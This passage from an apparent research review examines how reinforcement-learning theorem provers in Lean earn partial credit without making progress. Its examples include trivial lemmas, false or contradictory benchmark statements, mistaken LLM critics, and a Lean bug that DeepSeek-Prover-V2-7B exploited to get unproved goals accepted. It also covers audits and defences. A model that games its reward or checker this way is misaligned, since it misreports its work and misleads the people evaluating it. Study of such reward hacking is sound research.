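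The human marks are some evidence that SU-01 did not simply learn to get high scores from its grader. Experts who had no part in the reward gave full marks to 10 of its 12 revised solutions. In one of the two failures, the model rearranged the columns of a grid in a way the problem did not allow, and in the other it left gaps in a long argument about strategy.

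## How can a prover earn partial credit without getting closer to a proof?

A prover can earn partial credit without making progress if four premises hold:

- The reward measures a proxy, a quantity such as the number of proved lemmas that stands in for progress towards a proof.
- Training makes any behaviour that raises the reward more probable.
- Some behaviours raise the proxy but not the chance of a finished proof.
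- Some of these useless behaviours are an easier source of reward than real progress.

Training then favours the useless behaviours. The prover only has to produce one by accident, and the reward makes it more likely to do so again. Suppose 5% of attempts contain a trivial lemma that earns 0.2, and 0.1% finish the proof and earn 1. The average reward per attempt is then 0.01 from trivial lemmas and 0.001 from proofs. Among groups of 32 attempts, 81% contain at least one trivial lemma, but only 3% contain a proof.

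A prover can earn partial credit without getting closer to a proof when the credited statement is true but doesn't help prove the theorem, when a judge gives credit by mistake, or when the checker accepts something that isn't a proof.

### True statements that don't help

The ten trivial lemmas that earned more than a theorem were all true, and so were the conjecturer's long statements joined with "or". A lemma that restates the target is also true, as is a theorem with contradictory hypotheses. Lean correctly accepts the proofs of these statements, but they don't bring the prover any closer to proving the target.

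Some training and test problems have such faults from the start. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. One example comes from an earlier version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with period N and no shorter period. The Lean version ruled out every period below N, including 0, but every word repeats with period 0 because shifting it by 0 places changes nothing. No word satisfies the hypotheses, so a prover could earn the full reward by deriving a contradiction, without doing any combinatorics.

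The researchers ran automatic checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 statements, many of them duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. Most concern possible faults, such as a division by something that might be 0, but 398 come with formal evidence of a definite fault. Half of the 398 involve axioms in the files of one collection, ProverBench. If a file declares a claim as an axiom, a prover can cite the claim instead of proving it.

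Other faults make a true claim false. One problem in the FormalMath collection is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. For example, a = 1 gives 2, and so does b = 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where Lean evaluates 1 − 4 as 0, so b = 1 gives 5. No other b gives 2 either, so the Lean version is false.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how such faults affect scores. They took 20 statements their checks had shown to be faulty, and neither of two provers could prove any of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover proved three and the other proved two. Statements that are weaker than intended, by contrast, raise scores because they are easier to prove. Provers scored lower on a corrected version of ProofNet than on the original.

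False statements do more harm when a system gives partial credit. Under an outcome reward, a false statement wastes computation but teaches the prover nothing wrong. A prover given partial credit, however, can keep earning rewards for lemmas and accepted steps on a statement it can never prove. Partial credit matters most for statements the prover has never proved, and the sample of mistranslated problems mentioned earlier suggests that these are the most likely to be false.

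### Judges that give credit by mistake

A language model that judges progress can give credit for a useless step. One safeguard is to combine its score with Lean's check of complete proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) uses this combination to guide a search without training the prover.

In their system, a language model proposes the next step of a proof plan in ordinary language, and each proposal becomes a branch of a search tree. The same model then acts as a critic and rates the proposal five times for usefulness, on a scale from 0 to 100. A prover also writes several complete Lean proofs that follow the plan. The branch's reward is

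```
reward = (average rating) / 100 + (share of the proofs that Lean accepts)
```

and the search returns more often to branches with a high reward.

With 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 76.3% of miniF2F without search, 74.2% with a search guided only by the critic, and 79.3% when the reward also included Lean's verdicts. These results don't settle whether the critic's ratings help. Lean checks complete proofs of the target, so its part of the reward stays at 0 until the prover has solved the problem. Until then, the critic alone guides both searches, so something other than Lean's verdicts must explain the difference between them.

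The safeguard is limited in that Lean's verdict on complete proofs can't correct a judge on a theorem the prover has never proved, because Lean has rejected every attempt.

### Checkers that accept something that isn't a proof

In April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion parameters, solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs without first reasoning in words. The 671-billion-parameter version solved only 16 under the same conditions, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. With written reasoning, the larger model solved 49, but these did not include 13 of the 23 that the smaller model had solved. Ren and colleagues attributed the smaller model's results to a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that it often used a particular group of library functions that the larger model did not.

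Some of these successes were not proofs. Lean had a fault outside the kernel that could leave a goal unproved without printing the usual warning. Vamshi and Yang credit Ren and colleagues with reporting that the smaller model exploited this fault. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it affected at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two by the smaller model on PutnamBench. In the two PutnamBench cases, Lean stopped processing the theorem before the kernel could check it. Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.20.0.

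Vamshi and Yang used an earlier version that still had the fault to audit every proof that Lean accepted from three provers on four benchmarks. They had Lean list the axioms each proof depends on. A proof with a gap depends on the axiom that `sorry` uses, even if the word `sorry` is not in the file. The usual check searches only for the word, so it had missed these proofs. When a proof also contained a construction already linked to the fault, they removed the construction and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

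All the false proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, which has 659 problems in the version they used:

| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

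Increasing the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 solved one more problem, not the five it seemed to solve before the audit. The audit also reversed the ranking of two provers. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B led Goedel-Prover-V2-8B by 44 problems to 36 before the audit but trailed it 25 to 36 afterward.

The tree search found more false proofs than independent attempts, but also more real ones. With 128 attempts, the share of false proofs was about the same for both methods, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search. A false proof could still harm a search, because it raises the reward of its branch and draws later attempts there.

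Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The smaller model's behavior is consistent with this, since its training included reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for every proof Lean accepted. But the test results don't show how often false proofs earned that reward during training, and the other two provers in the audit produced no false proofs.

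This fault affected the outcome reward, so removing partial credit would not have prevented it. But partial credit can create more opportunities to exploit such a fault, because a system that rewards individual lemmas also rewards false proofs of them.

### What the defences cost

Each of the main defences either attacks one of the four premises or helps researchers notice the failure:

| Defence | Premise it attacks | Main cost |
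|---|---|---|
| Reward a lemma only if the theorem follows from it | Useless behaviour can earn credit | A good lemma earns nothing until the prover can link it to the theorem |
| Recheck proofs with a strict, independent checker | Useless behaviour can earn credit | More computation, and the loss of some valid proofs |
| Use the signal only to guide the search | Training follows the reward | The prover learns less from failed attempts |
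| Fade out partial credit during training | Training follows the proxy | Theorems without a proof stop providing a signal |
| Cap partial credit and keep the finished proof as the largest reward | Useless behaviour is an easier source of reward | Less credit for real progress |
| Score the prover on theorems kept out of training | None, but it can reveal the failure | Fewer theorems to train on |

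If the theorem has to follow from the lemma, trivial lemmas can't earn credit, but restatements of the theorem still can. The system therefore also has to check that the lemma is easier to prove than the theorem.

A cap is less effective than it looks under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. Suppose exactly one attempt in a group of 32 earns partial credit for a trivial lemma. Its advantage depends on whether another attempt proves the theorem:

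| Credit for the trivial lemma | Advantage if no attempt proves the theorem | Advantage if another attempt proves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | −0.12 |

If no attempt succeeds, cutting the credit from 0.2 to 0.01 makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks by the same factor. The trivial lemma still gets the same advantage as a lone proof would. The cap only works on theorems that the prover sometimes proves, where partial credit matters least. Leaving out the division would keep small credits small. Kim and Yun avoid the problem by adding their step scores after GRPO has computed the advantages.

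Fading out partial credit has a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues used their consistency reward for planned lemmas only early in training, after which training depended on finished proofs. But if a prover has already learned to pad its attempts with trivial lemmas, removing the bonus may not stop the padding. Training can correct it only on theorems where some attempts succeed, because when all attempts at a theorem fail, they all have an advantage of 0 and nothing discourages the padding.

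Using the signal only to guide the search avoids rewarding the prover for collecting a bonus repeatedly. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues chose this approach for QEDCartographer. They also discuss limiting what the prover can do, which leaves fewer ways to do this, but every such limit reduces the number of theorems it can prove.

A strict checker involves a similar trade-off. Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids tactics that rely on Lean's compiler, which has had bugs. It therefore rejects some valid proofs that use those tactics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that comparator doesn't solve every problem, including the bug that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited. They recommend also using a repaired version of Lean, and applying the strictest checks to the training reward as well as the final evaluation.

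Upgrading Mathlib can make a prover look worse. Vamshi and Yang cite 2025 measurements by Gu and colleagues, in which the same 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 90% of miniF2F with an older version of Mathlib and 80% with a newer one. Researchers who upgrade during training therefore have to measure the prover again before they can tell whether it has improved.

Listing the axioms behind accepted proofs takes much less time. If 1% of attempts pass the ordinary check and both checks take equally long, auditing those attempts adds only 1% to the checking time. The audit must also reject a proof if Lean has no record of the theorem, which can happen when Lean stops before the kernel's check. But neither an audit nor a stricter checker can detect contradictory hypotheses or a mistranslated statement, because the proof may still be valid.

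Scoring a prover on theorems kept out of training can reveal habits that earn partial credit without helping the prover, but it can't by itself reveal a fault in the checker. The false proofs also raised the score on PutnamBench, a test benchmark, so the test score needs the same audit as the training reward.

### Comparing partial credit with finished proofs

Researchers can look for the failure by plotting two curves over the course of training. One shows the average partial credit per attempt, without the reward for finished proofs. The other shows the share of held-out theorems that the prover proves with a fixed number of attempts, counting only proofs that pass the audit. The warning sign is a point where partial credit keeps rising and finished proofs stop increasing. In this invented example, it comes at round 100:

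| Training round | Partial credit per attempt | Held-out theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 150 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.70 | 27% |

The gap could also arise because the remaining theorems are too hard, or because the prover is learning lemmas that will lead to proofs later. To test whether partial credit is at fault, researchers could return to the model from round 100 and train two copies, one with partial credit and one without. If the copy without partial credit proves more theorems, the credit was holding the prover back. This test roughly doubles the compute needed for the training it repeats. Reading a sample of high-scoring attempts is easier and may reveal padding immediately.

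Ji and colleagues published reward and test-score curves from training Leanabell-Prover-V2, and both rose. But the reward came mostly from finished proofs, with a smaller part for correct formatting, so its curve doesn't isolate partial credit. The test problems were also a sample of the training problems. The curves show that training worked on those problems, but they could not have revealed a prover that earned partial credit without improving on new theorems.

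Rajaee and colleagues' experiment comes closer because the share of accepted tactics rose much more than the share of theorems proved, but they report only the values before and after training. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar gap in self-play without the Guide.
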